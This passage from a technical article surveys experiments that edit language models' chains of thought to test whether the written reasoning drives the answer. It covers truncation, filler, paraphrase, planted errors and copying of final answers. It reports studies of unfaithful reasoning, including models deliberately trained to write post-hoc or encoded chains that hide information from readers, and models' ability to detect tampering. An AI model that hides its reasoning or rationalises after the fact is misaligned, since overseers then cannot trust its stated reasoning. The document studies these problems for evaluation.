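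Models can even do worse with part of a chain than with none. In *Broken Chains* (2026), Su, Purushothaman and colleagues limited four models to a fraction of the tokens they normally used on competition mathematics. With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of the problems with a chain, but 53% when it had to answer without reasoning. With 30% of its tokens, the figures were 7% and 47%. Gemini 3 Flash also did worse with a truncated chain (17%) than with no reasoning (67%). Grok 4.1 was the exception, solving 83% of the problems with a chain limited to a tenth of its usual tokens.

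Su and colleagues suggest that incomplete chains mislead models, but the models may instead have run out of tokens before answering. The researchers do not say whether the models had to answer when they reached the limit. With a tenth of their tokens, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 got almost nothing right when using a chain, as expected if they never reached an answer. The percentages are also consistent with a set of only 30 problems, so they are rough.

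If partial chains mislead models, the flip rate after truncation can overstate how much a model uses its chain, as it can after a planted mistake. Question-only accuracy would also overestimate how often the model recomputes the answer, because the model would recover fewer answers from a broken chain than from the question alone. It is therefore worth forcing an answer after every cut, counting missing answers separately from wrong ones, and comparing accuracy at each cut with question-only accuracy.

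### Redundancy among the steps

The remaining steps can also make up for a deleted one, as they may have done for Kimi-K2.5. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) tested five open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems to measure how much of a chain can be deleted before the remaining steps fail to make up for it.

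1. They kept only problems that the model solved with its chain and got wrong in at least four of five attempts without it.
2. They removed "shortcut" steps, each of which was enough for the answer by itself or stated it outright.
3. They found the shortest opening part of the chain that still led to the right answer in at least four of five attempts. This discarded any checking that came afterwards.
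4. They removed further steps from this opening part for as long as the model could still answer correctly. The remaining steps also had to be reasonably likely text for the model to write.

On average, between 18% and 31% of the steps in the opening part were enough to preserve the answer, depending on the model and the problems. If the opening part has 40 steps and 10 are enough, an experimenter could delete the other 30 together without changing the answer, and deleting any one of them alone would probably not change it either. Someone who tested single steps might conclude that the model ignores most of its chain, although it could rarely solve these problems without a chain.

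Nikankin and colleagues got the smallest sets by using the model's internal signals to choose which steps to remove. But removing steps in random order worked almost as well, leaving 22% to 33% of the steps. So there may be many small sets that are enough, and even a step in one of them may be replaceable.

The model still had to fill the gaps between the remaining steps, and it may have used stored mathematical skills for this. It may also have recomputed some answers from the question, because a filter based on five attempts is noisy. But stored answers can't explain most of the result. Using invented facts wouldn't remove the chain's redundancy either, since a chain can repeat an invented fact as easily as a real one.

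### Paraphrasing and shuffling

A paraphrase keeps the chain's stated information, so the answer should stay the same whether the model reads the chain or ignores it. An unchanged answer is therefore almost no evidence about whether the model uses the chain. It is evidence against the model relying on information hidden in particular words or punctuation, but recomputation can confound this too. If a model hides information in its wording but can also answer without a chain, a paraphrase may destroy the hidden information and leave the answer unchanged.

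A changed answer also needs checking, since the paraphrasing model may have dropped a number or corrected an error. The experimenter can compare the facts and figures in the original and paraphrased chains before drawing conclusions about hidden information.

An experiment with shuffled text shows how little these edits can reveal about use. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, had a model write a chain, placed it in the context of a second model (or the same one again), and asked for an answer. In one set-up, with 1,500 multiple-choice questions, they got these results:

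| What the model read besides the question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.9 |
| The full chain | 84.2 |
| The chain with its sentences in random order | 83.5 |
| The chain in groups of three words, in random order | 78.3 |
| The chain with all its words in random order | 69.6 |

The chain raised accuracy by 34 points, so the model must have used it on many questions. But shuffling the sentences lowered accuracy by less than one point, and even putting the words in random order preserved more than half of the benefit. An experimenter who ran only the sentence-shuffling test could have concluded that the chain made no difference, when the model just didn't need the sentences in order.

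Removing sentences that declared the answer made little or no difference, and accuracy fell smoothly as Wang and Wei cut more from the end of the chain. The model was therefore not just copying a conclusion. Useful information was spread throughout the text, so one deletion or rewording is less likely to change the answer.

### Replacing the chain with filler

Replacing the whole chain with filler amounts to a question-only control with extra computation, so it tests whether the model needs the chain's content.

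The extra computation can help a model recall stored facts as well as do arithmetic. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 1,000 short factual questions from each of two collections. Most questions required a single fact, so there was little to work out in steps. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length.

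| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with filler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 20.6 | 26.2 |
| EntityQuestions | 45.7 | 55.4 |

One question was when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 without reasoning. It gave the correct year, 2018, both with the full-length filler and with its own reasoning, which had mostly restated the question and planned a search.

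Reasoning mode itself might improve the model's answers, whatever text the chain contains. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues kept the model in reasoning mode but wrote the filler sentence only once. Repeating the sentence gave consistently better results, so the extra length helped. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and got worse beyond that. No amount of filler fully matched the model's own reasoning in comparisons over as many as 100 attempts per question.

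For a single attempt, though, filler did nearly as well as ordinary reasoning. Elsewhere in the paper, the model's average accuracy with ordinary reasoning is 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. If these figures are comparable with the others, reasoning raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified by 7.3 points, and replacing the reasoning with filler lowered it by only 1.7. A researcher who ran only the filler test would get a fair measure of how much the model needs the chain's content, but would greatly underestimate how much it gains from having a chain.

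An experimenter can avoid most of the extra computation by using very short filler. Zaman and Srivastava replaced each chain with a single "...", citing their earlier finding that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements. They did this in cases where the model had followed a planted hint but its chain didn't mention the hint. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many of their set-ups, and 60% of the time in one. The hint stayed in the prompt, so some of the unchanged answers may have come from the hint. Running both short and long filler would show how many answers the model recovers only because it has more room to compute.

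Zaman and Srivastava also ran the unlearning test on chains of this kind, and the models ranked differently than on the filler test. Gemma 3 4B depended more on its chain by the filler test and less by the unlearning test, while Llama 3.2 3B showed the opposite. Part of the reason may be that the unlearning test covers only questions where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain, and blanking the chain is least likely to change the answer to those questions.

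The kind of filler can matter too. Wang and Wei replaced chains with Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic and saw almost no gain over the question alone. They used different models and questions from Gekhman and colleagues, so it isn't clear whether the text or the models explain the different results. A small pilot with several kinds of filler would show whether the choice matters for the model under test.

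### Remaining facts can prompt recall

Text left after an edit can help a model recall a missing fact even if the text doesn't contain that fact. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from Gemini's reasoning and removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer. They then gave the remaining facts to the model with its reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length.

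For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but it could when its context listed the first nine. If an experimenter deleted only the sentence about the tenth king from a chain, the names of the other nine could prompt the model to recall him. A control that includes only the question would not detect this, which is another reason to include the remaining steps in the control.

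### Swapping in text from another chain

Instead of filler, an experimenter can insert reasoning from a different question. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, did this for single steps in 1,733 chains from open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They chose steps where the model's internal states suggested it had already settled on an answer. They replaced each one with text of the same length from another question's chain, left the other steps in place, and had the model answer again. For comparison, they made the same kind of swap at a nearby step and at a random one.

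| Step replaced | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Settled step, all tasks | −0.2 |
| Nearby step, all tasks | −2.0 |
| Random step, all tasks | −2.1 |
| Settled step, object-tracking task | +9.7 |
| Settled step, PrOntoQA (logic) | −8.8 |

They concluded that models ignore the settled steps when first producing their answers. The experiment does not establish this, because the earlier steps remained and may have contained the same information. Even a swap at a random step lowered the score by only about two points, which is what redundancy among the steps would produce.

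The overall figure also combines opposite effects, since swapping the text helped on the object-tracking task and hurt on PrOntoQA. The −0.2 does not apply to steps in general, because Li and colleagues chose steps that seemed to come after the decision.

### Why PrOntoQA might be different

Saparov and He (2022) introduced PrOntoQA in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. A program generates its logic questions from a small set of rules and categories, and the categories are often invented. In an example from *How to think step-by-step* (2024), the model is told that Max is a lempus, every lempus is a tumpus and every tumpus is bright, and it has to say whether Max is bright.

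Li and colleagues attribute the larger loss to rare words and to the way each step depends on the one before. For example, deleting the statement that Max is a tumpus removes the premise the next step needs.

The lack of stored knowledge could be another reason. No model learned about lempuses in pretraining, so its weights can't supply a missing link. But the question contains all the rules, so the model can reread them and has to recompute only the deduction.

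Stored facts do seem to help with that kind of recomputation. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, asked three open models questions that required six linked facts, with reasoning switched off:

| Where the model could find the facts | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| In its weights only | 2–6 |
| In the prompt, under invented names | 4–29 |
| In the prompt, under real names, and in its weights | 36–71 |

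The models did much better when the facts were in both the prompt and the weights. Stored knowledge could help in the same way on a logic question. A model that loses a step about cats being mammals can use what it already knows to help rebuild the deduction, which it can't do if the step is about a made-up category such as lempuses.

Other tasks in the donor-swap study suggest that this explanation is incomplete. ProsQA also uses invented words such as "wumpus", and the models got almost none of its questions right without a chain, yet swapping a settled step hurt accuracy only on PrOntoQA. In a related truncation test, cutting ProsQA chains at a settled step gave accuracy 10.3 points higher than cutting them nearby, although this result came from only 39 chains. Stored facts are also little help in tracking which person holds which object, and on that task the swap improved accuracy. ProsQA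 is a problem for Li and colleagues' explanation too, because it also has rare words and linked steps.

The replacement text may also have misled the model on PrOntoQA. If it came from another PrOntoQA question, it could have used the same small vocabulary and made a false statement about Max or tumpuses, which the model might have treated as a real premise. A passage about an unrelated subject would be easier to ignore.

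Researchers could test these explanations with the three versions of PrOntoQA's questions. Besides the invented version, PrOntoQA has a true version with real categories and a false one with statements such as "Vertebrates are carnivores". The logic has the same form in all three.

| Version | If rare words cause the loss | If missing knowledge causes the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | Large loss | Large loss |
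| True | Small loss | Small loss |
| False | Small loss | Large loss |

If the links between steps are the cause, the loss should be similar in all three versions. As with matched worlds, the experimenter would also need to measure accuracy with the original chains in each version. Saparov and He found that the older models GPT-3 and InstructGPT were much less likely to take a wrong turn in their reasoning when the categories were true. Until someone runs this comparison, missing knowledge is a plausible but unestablished contributor to the 8.8-point loss.

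### Checking the tests on purpose-trained models

Researchers rarely know how a model really reached its answer, which makes it hard to tell whether an editing test works. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, dealt with this by training models to reason in particular ways. They fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B-Think on three tasks: making a string of 0s and 1s alternate with as few swaps as possible, calculating dates, and finding the largest island in a grid. They made four versions:

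- The baseline model learned from ordinary, correct chains.
- The post-hoc model received the answer in the prompt and learned to write reasoning for it.
- The encoded model learned to write chains in a code that replaced numbers and important words.
- The internalised model learned to write reasoning about an unrelated task and then give the right answer.

They then removed each chain, paraphrased it or replaced it with unrelated reasoning, and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. They expected these patterns:

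| Model | Chain removed | Chain paraphrased | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Falls | Little change | Falls |
| Post-hoc | Little change | No prediction | No prediction |
| Encoded | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Internalised | Falls | Little change | Little change |

In line with the main predictions, removing the chain identified the post-hoc model, paraphrasing it identified the encoded model, and replacing it with unrelated reasoning identified the internalised model. However, some signals were unstable. On the island task, the paraphrase test detected the code best early in training. The encoded and internalised models were also hard to train without losing accuracy, which may explain some of the departures from the expected pattern.

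The scores need care. If p is the probability of the answer with the original chain and q is its probability without one, the score for removing the chain is

Necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

A score of 0 means that the probability did not change, and a score near 1 is supposed to mean that the model needed its chain. But a fall from 99% to 90% gives a score of 0.83, while a fall from 50% to 10% gives only 0.54. On easy questions, a small change in confidence can therefore produce a high score even though the model would almost always give the same answer. Reporting p and q alongside the score would reveal these cases.

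The post-hoc model's results show that the necessity score is low when the answer is available elsewhere. After Liu and colleagues removed the chain, the prompt still contained the answer, so the model could copy it. A model that took its answer from the chain but could give it just as confidently without one would get the same low score. None of the four versions tested this case.

One way to test it would be to train a model to follow its chain on questions that it can also answer without one. The tasks in this study were unsuitable for that. Liu and colleagues chose them because a different small model, Qwen3-4B, got only 15% to 18% right without a chain and over 90% with one, so a model was unlikely to recompute the answer silently and appear not to have used its chain.

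## Putting a wrong step or answer into the chain

If an experimenter deletes a step, the model has to recover it or do without it, but if the experimenter replaces it with a false one, the context contradicts the model's stored knowledge, and the answer shows which one the model followed. Suppose the question asks who the wife of the performer of Imagine is. The experimenter changes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" to "The performer of Imagine is Bob Marley" and makes the model answer immediately. The model followed the context if it answers "Rita Marley", and relied on its stored knowledge of the performer if it answers "Yoko Ono".

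Neither answer shows whether the model relied on the chain before the edit, when the chain matched its stored knowledge. A model that normally takes Lennon's name from the chain might still reject Marley's because it contradicts that knowledge. A surprising sentence might also mislead a model that normally ignores its chain, a risk represented by m in the toy model of the flip rate.

### When the context contradicts stored knowledge

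This kind of disagreement is called a knowledge conflict. Most studies of it put the false statement in the prompt rather than in a chain of thought, but they show how much the outcome depends on details the experimenter chooses.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) asked each model the same questions in several wordings and treated an answer as a belief only if the model gave it consistently. They then gave the model passages that agreed with a belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model consistently answered that a boulder from an asteroid impact had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a passage attributing them to the gravity of Mars was a plausible contradiction, and a passage attributing them to a dance party was an absurd one.

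In one task, GPT-5.2 was told to ignore a passage and answer from stored knowledge. It answered 89.2% of the questions correctly when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage was absurd, and 33.7% when the passage was wrong but plausible. In another task, it had to answer from the passage alone, and its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with its stored knowledge. So the passage and the stored knowledge each influenced GPT-5.2's answers even when it was supposed to use only the other.

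A believable error in a chain will therefore probably change more answers than a ridiculous one, even if the model uses its chain equally in both cases. Sun and colleagues also found that models followed a false passage more when it included an explanation, and that repeating the passage could be as effective as adding an explanation. Chains often repeat their intermediate results, so replacing every mention of Lennon should change more answers than replacing only one.

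Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer, so flip rates after planted errors could fall with model size even if models' use of the chain stays the same. The wording of the question can matter even more. In one model, Qwen3-14B, changing only the wording shifted the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points.

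They also measured what each model could recall when the context didn't contradict the answer. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test, so when they accepted a false author, the context had not overridden any stored knowledge. An experimenter who plants "Bob Marley" should likewise check that the model knows who performed *Imagine*.

The experimenter should also check that the model knows who married Bob Marley. The edited sentence doesn't name Rita Marley, so to give her name the model has to accept a false premise and then recall a true fact that fits it. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) found that models are bad at this. The researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise and asked whether one event causes another. Accuracy was at least 90% when the premise agreed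 with what the models knew and between 60% and 75% when it added something new. When it contradicted their knowledge, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. A planted error can therefore produce answers that match neither the edited chain nor the model's stored knowledge, so changes to the predicted wrong answer are worth counting separately from all other changes.

### Three responses to a wrong step

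Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors in chains to measure how tightly the written text constrains what the model does next. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes a chain of at least three steps. The experimenters keep the question only if the final answer is right.
2. They replace one step with a wrong version, about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through.
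3. They delete everything after the wrong step.
4. The model continues from there until it gives an answer.
5. They sort the result into one of three types, using a second language model as a judge in unclear cases.

In one example, a girl with 5 apples buys 3 more, and the chain gives a total of 8. The experimenters change the 3 to a 7 and the total to 12. In a silent bypass, the model gives 8 without mentioning the change. In self-correction, it notes that the problem says 3, then gives 8. In error propagation, it uses the 12 and gets the answer wrong.

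Their main results come from 21,238 continuations by Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Questions | Accuracy with original chain (%) | Error propagation (%) | Self-correction (%) | Silent bypass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 94.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8 | 22.3 | 36.3 | 41.5 |
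| BBH | 57.9 | 40.9 | 21.7 | 37.4 |

Errors propagated more often on questions the model found harder. This was also true within MMLU, where the format and the kinds of edit stayed the same. Propagation ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology questions to 53.7% on global facts questions. Jia and Mu concluded that the chain does not determine the answer on easy tasks but starts to do so on hard ones.

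The comparison between collections had an obvious flaw, because the GSM8K edits changed numbers or operators and the other edits changed statements in words. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations. These are the propagation rates for the two arithmetic tasks:

| Kind of edit | GSM8K (%) | Multistep arithmetic from BBH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or operator | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| Wrong statement in words | 6.5 | 18.6 |

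Propagation was higher on the harder task with both kinds of edit, so the kind of edit can't explain the whole pattern. In a regression on all 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of edit for 0.8%.

That second figure understates how much the kind of edit matters. On multistep arithmetic, changing a number instead of a statement raised propagation by 46 points. Moving from the easy task to the hard one raised it by only 12 points when the edits were in words. But on two other BBH tasks, evaluating logical expressions and counting objects, numerical edits propagated less than verbal ones. An error seems to matter most when it changes something the model needs for the rest of the calculation.

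The size of a numerical error hardly mattered. Adding one to a number misled Gemma about as often as doubling it and adding three, and the rates differed by at most four points on each task. Plausibility, by contrast, had a large effect on GPT-5.2. The difference may arise because a model has stored knowledge about moons but none about how many apples a girl in a story bought.

### How reliable are the labels?

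Whether a continuation is classed as silent bypass or self-correction depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Jia and Mu tried four sets of instructions on the 15,336 continuations that had not propagated the error, and the share classed as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The propagation rate stayed the same under all four only because Jia and Mu excluded continuations classed as propagation from this test.

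They got better evidence from two people who independently labelled 500 continuations. The two agreed on 97.4% of them. Their labels matched the published ones on 96.2% when the labels only separated propagation from everything else, but on 76.0% when they separated all three types. Most of the difference came from continuations that the published labels called self-correction and both people called bypass. Often the planted sentence named an option that didn't exist, or the correct option, and the model carried on without comment. Some of the planted steps were therefore not wrong, so an experimenter should check them before running the model.

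The human study also found that the published labels overcounted propagation on BBH. Of 35 BBH continuations sampled because the automatic rule had labeled them propagation, 14 had reached the right answer. In most of these, the program that extracts answers had read a stray letter "A" as the answer. In a small random sample, the propagation rate under the human labels was 24% on BBH, 15% on MMLU and zero on GSM8K. The order is the same under the published labels, but BBH's rate in that sample was 44%. The multistep arithmetic result is less vulnerable to this error because its answers are whole numbers.

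Propagation rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the same ordering as Gemma's, with 12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BBH. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on a reasoning model's outputs, had rates of only 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%, although it was less accurate than Gemma on all three. Jia and Mu attribute the low rates to a habit of checking its work. However, they edited only the steps that the model writes after its thinking section. If that section stayed in the context, the model could have read the correct result there.

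### Does continuing the chain prevent recomputation?

Jia and Mu made the model continue its chain from the wrong step because they thought this would stop it from working out the answer again. They argue that a model shown an edited chain and asked for the answer in a new message can return to the question and start over.

This claim doesn't hold. In both cases the question stays in the context, and the model can read it before writing every token. As in the adding mistakes test, a model that continues the chain also has room to redo the calculation in writing. Their example of self-correction depends on this, because the model has to be able to read the problem to object that the number in the problem is 3. A new message may encourage models to start again more often, but that is a difference of degree, and running both formats on the same edited chains would measure it.

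The 94.5% bypass rate on GSM8K is what we would expect if the model recomputed the answer. Jia and Mu explain it by "arithmetic shortcuts" that reach the answer without the edited text. These shortcuts amount to recomputation, because the model has to take the information from the question or the correct steps before the edit and then apply its stored skill at arithmetic.

The way they selected questions makes recovery even easier. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly, and everything before the wrong step was the model's own correct text. The model had already reached the right answer from that point once, and it could do so again by ignoring one sentence.

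A propagation rate therefore reflects how often the model both depends on the wrong step and fails to recover from it. Suppose a model uses its chain on 90% of questions, easy or hard, and planted errors never mislead it on the other 10%. If it recovers from 96% of errors on easy questions and 55% on hard ones, the propagation rates are 0.9 × 0.04 = 3.6% and 0.9 × 0.45 = 40.5%. These rates are close to the figures for GSM8K and BBH, even though this hypothetical model uses its chain equally often on easy and hard questions.

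The results also fit Jia and Mu's view that Gemma makes little use of its chain on easy questions, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, it shows when an error in the context is likely to survive, which is useful when, for instance, an AI agent receives a wrong result from a tool.

### Copying the last line

A model can also ignore the reasoning and still depend on the chain, by copying an answer written there. Garcia tested this in the experiments that followed the question-only control. The chains came from GSM8K and ended with a sentence such as "The answer is 24". Garcia corrupted the first, middle or final third of each chain by changing numbers and swapping operators, then made the model answer. In a second version of the chains, Garcia took out the final answer sentence and kept the rest of the reasoning. These are the accuracies for Qwen 2.5-3B:

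| Part corrupted | With answer sentence (%) | Without answer sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| First third | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| Middle third | 97.0 | 89.7 |
| Final third | 21.0 | 92.0 |

Most of the apparent importance of the late steps came from the answer sentence, which contained no reasoning. Corrupting the final third of the chain lowered accuracy by 0.760 with that sentence in place, but by only 0.040 without it. Once the sentence was gone, the middle of the chain mattered slightly more than the final third.

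The intact answer sentence also hid the effect of errors elsewhere in the chain. Corrupting the middle third didn't lower accuracy when the model could copy the answer from the end, but lowered it by about six points when the model couldn't.

Garcia then varied the steps and the stated answer separately:

| Steps | Stated answer | Qwen 2.5-3B accuracy (%) | Qwen3-8B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
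| Correct | Correct | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | Correct | 95 | 98.7 |
| Correct | Wrong | 40 | 35.3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 4.7 |

A correct answer in the last line made up for almost any damage to the steps. The steps still had some influence. When the stated answer was wrong, Qwen 2.5-3B was right 40% of the time with correct steps and 2% with wrong ones.

Garcia calls the tendency to follow the last line "answer-text readout dominance". It occurs even when the model can work out the correct answer from the steps. When Garcia removed the answer sentence from another set of chains, the 3-billion-parameter model answered 58% of the questions correctly, but when a strongly worded wrong answer followed the same steps, it gave that answer 87% of the time. The model also followed a wrong last line in chains it had written itself, 69% of the time, compared with 63% in prepared ones.

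The position of the wrong answer matters a lot. Qwen 2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer 59% of the time when it was the last line of the chain, but only 2% of the time when Garcia moved it to a heading before the question.

Larger models copied the wrong answer much less often. With the same format, the rate was 59% for Qwen 2.5-7B, 6% for the 14-billion-parameter version and 1% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Phi-4, also with 14 billion parameters, copied it 30% of the time. The largest Qwen model answered 94% of questions correctly despite the wrong last line, but only 30% when given the question alone, so it seems to have worked out most of its answers from the steps. Garcia tested no larger models, but the problem may be small in current frontier models.

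Removing the answer sentence can introduce new errors. When Garcia replaced it with a sentence about verifying the computation, Qwen 2.5-7B reversed the sign of 94 out of 100 answers. With a more neutral replacement, the model still answered only 27% of uncorrupted chains correctly, compared with 61% with the answer sentence included. Experimenters should therefore check accuracy on uncorrupted chains after any format change.

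### How copying and recomputation distort the result

Copying can make a model look more dependent on its reasoning than it is, while recomputation makes it look less dependent. Suppose a model copies the last line on 40% of questions and works from the steps on the other 60%, but can recover from any wrong step by recomputing it. If an experimenter changes the last line, 40% of the answers flip, all because of copying. If the experimenter changes only an earlier step, no answers flip. Neither experiment shows that the model uses the steps on 60% of questions.

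This may explain why studies disagree about which steps matter most. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports that numerical errors in GSM8K chains reduced accuracy more the later they appeared. An error in the last of four steps lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 51.69%, compared with 14.64% for an error in the second. The paper suggests that models become committed to their line of reasoning and can no longer correct it. But the last step of such a chain usually contains the result, so a model that copies the result would produce the same pattern.

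Jia and Mu found the opposite. Across all their questions, propagation fell from 33.5% for errors a quarter of the way through to 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through. They never planted an error at the very end, and the model always had to write the rest of the chain itself. Late errors also left the model more correct text to rely on and fewer remaining steps that could go wrong.

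Garcia presents the GSM8K result as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' corruption method, but the model in the original test wrote a new ending after the planted mistake, so it had no prepared answer to copy. Such copying is mainly a problem in experiments that leave the original ending in place or corrupt it directly. *Process or Result?* (2025) had already described how manipulated ending tokens can lead reasoning models to ignore correct steps.

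Copying may also have affected one of Jia and Mu's tests. When they inserted confident statements of a wrong answer into Llama's GSM8K chains, 97.7% of the continuations were empty. Llama apparently treated the inserted statement as the end of its reasoning. Jia and Mu counted these cases as propagation but left them out of their main results. Leaving them out seems right, because the model never reasoned from the false statement.

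### Do models notice the edit?

If a model detected that someone had edited its chain, it might treat the text as unreliable or as a sign of a test, and its answers would then be poor evidence of how it normally reasons. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four large open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* They edited half of the chains, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

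When nothing in the prompt mentioned tampering, the models detected changes to their chains no better than chance. When warned that someone might have changed the chain, they usually did only slightly better. They often failed to notice even that the second half of the chain had been deleted. They spotted changes to other models' chains about as well as changes to their own, so they don't seem to recognise their own reasoning.

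Napa and colleagues then told the models what kind of change had been made and asked where it was. Accuracy was in the low single digits for a deleted or paraphrased step, but ranged from 42.5% to 89.5% for an inserted step unrelated to the problem. Suspicion is therefore generally unlikely to distort editing experiments on these models unless the inserted text is plainly out of place. But none of these edits was designed to introduce a wrong calculation or false fact, and the study left out proprietary frontier models because their developers don't let outsiders write part of the chain.

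A model can recover from an error without detecting that someone inserted it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of edit to the chains of nine open reasoning models. The edits included wrong steps, invented facts, random characters, unrelated text and harmless rewordings. They made them at five points in each chain, then had the model continue eight times. Every model had originally solved all the problems. The models usually recovered, and most nearly always did. Early edits did more damage, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often.

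Models often began to recover by expressing doubt. After one invented fact about multiplying by 9, a model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the wording of the problem. In unedited chains, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It removed expressions of doubt from the text, the model continued in the same confident style, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit. Early paraphrasing also shortened many models' chains by about 60%. A paraphrase can therefore change the answer by reducing self-checking, even if the original wording carried no hidden information.

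Longer chains are another sign that a model has recovered by doing extra work. In eight of the nine models, a wrong step lengthened the chain by 9% to 32%, in each case more than the change after a harmless step written by another model. An experimenter who records only the final answer will miss this work.

To see whether recovery depends on the chain or on the model, von Recum and colleagues had one model continue another's edited chain:

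| Who wrote the chain | Continued by the 1.5-billion-parameter model (%) | Continued by QwQ-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The 1.5-billion-parameter model | 65.3 | 97.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 67.1 | 99.3 |

The share of problems where most continuations were right changed by about 32 percentage points when a different model continued the chain, and by about two when a different model wrote it. So resistance to a planted error mostly measures how well a model can solve the problem from that point. It is poor evidence of how much the model that wrote the chain had relied on the original text.

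### Errors that models can fix but don't

Some models can correct an error but leave it in place. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models respond to the same error in a user's message and in their own output, and calls the difference a blind spot. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that 14 open models had an average blind-spot rate of 64.5%, and that adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a rate of 41.4%.

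An error that propagates is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked the knowledge to correct it. In the *Imagine* example, a model might answer "Rita Marley" even though it would have objected to the same claim from a user. Running the edited chain with and without "Wait" would show how often the model had the correct fact available but didn't use it.

The reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues tested gained much less from the same word. On logic problems, it improved recovery from wrong steps by no more than one percentage point, probably because these models already recovered from most of them. When the inserted text was the opening of an unrelated chain, the word improved recovery by up to 20.5 points.

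Models also differ in whether they mention a correction. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) describes a case where Gemini 3 Flash called a planted arithmetic error a typo and recomputed the value, and another where a model changed its approach after an error without mentioning the error. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) distinguishes recoveries that the written text supports from those it doesn't, and finds signs that they have different mechanisms. Silent recoveries are harder to interpret in an editing study, because the text looks the same whether the model detected the error and worked around it or never used the sentence.

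### Telling copying, recomputation and correction apart

An experimenter can separate these behaviours by planting errors that lead to different answers. In the apple problem, the correct total is 8. Suppose the edited chain reads "She buys 7 more apples. The answer is 9", and the model must answer immediately. The model would get 9 by copying the last line, 12 by adding the false 7 to the 5 in the question, and 8 by recomputing the total with the correct figure.

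If a model needs to write more to correct an error, the answer sentence prevents it from doing so. The experimenter therefore also runs a second version without that sentence and lets the model continue the chain.

| What the model does | Immediate answer, with "The answer is 9" | Continued chain, with no stated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the last line | 9 | There is no answer to copy |
| Follows the wrong step | 12 | 12 |
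| Recomputes without writing | 8 | 8, with no mention of the error |
| Corrects the error only in writing | 9 or 12 | 8, after replacing the 7 with a 3 |

The pattern identifies a behaviour only over many questions, since a single answer could be a lucky guess or an arithmetic slip. The edited step also shouldn't state its own result, because if the chain had read "5 + 7 = 12", the model could have copied the 12 from it.

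A third version can show where a recovery came from. After the model has written its chain, the experimenter removes the 3 from the question, along with any earlier step that repeats it. If the model relied on the question or those steps, it should stop answering 8, because its weights store how to add but not how many apples this girl bought. In the *Imagine* example, the question never contained Lennon's name, so removing other mentions of it from the chain would leave the weights as the only source. A model that still answered "Yoko Ono" would be using knowledge stored in its weights.

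## Removing the knowledge from the weights

An experimenter with access to a model's weights can try to remove the stored copy of a fact. In the *Imagine* example, a little further training of a kind called unlearning can make the model less likely to produce Lennon's name when a question depends on who performed the song. The experimenter then checks whether the model still answers "Yoko Ono".

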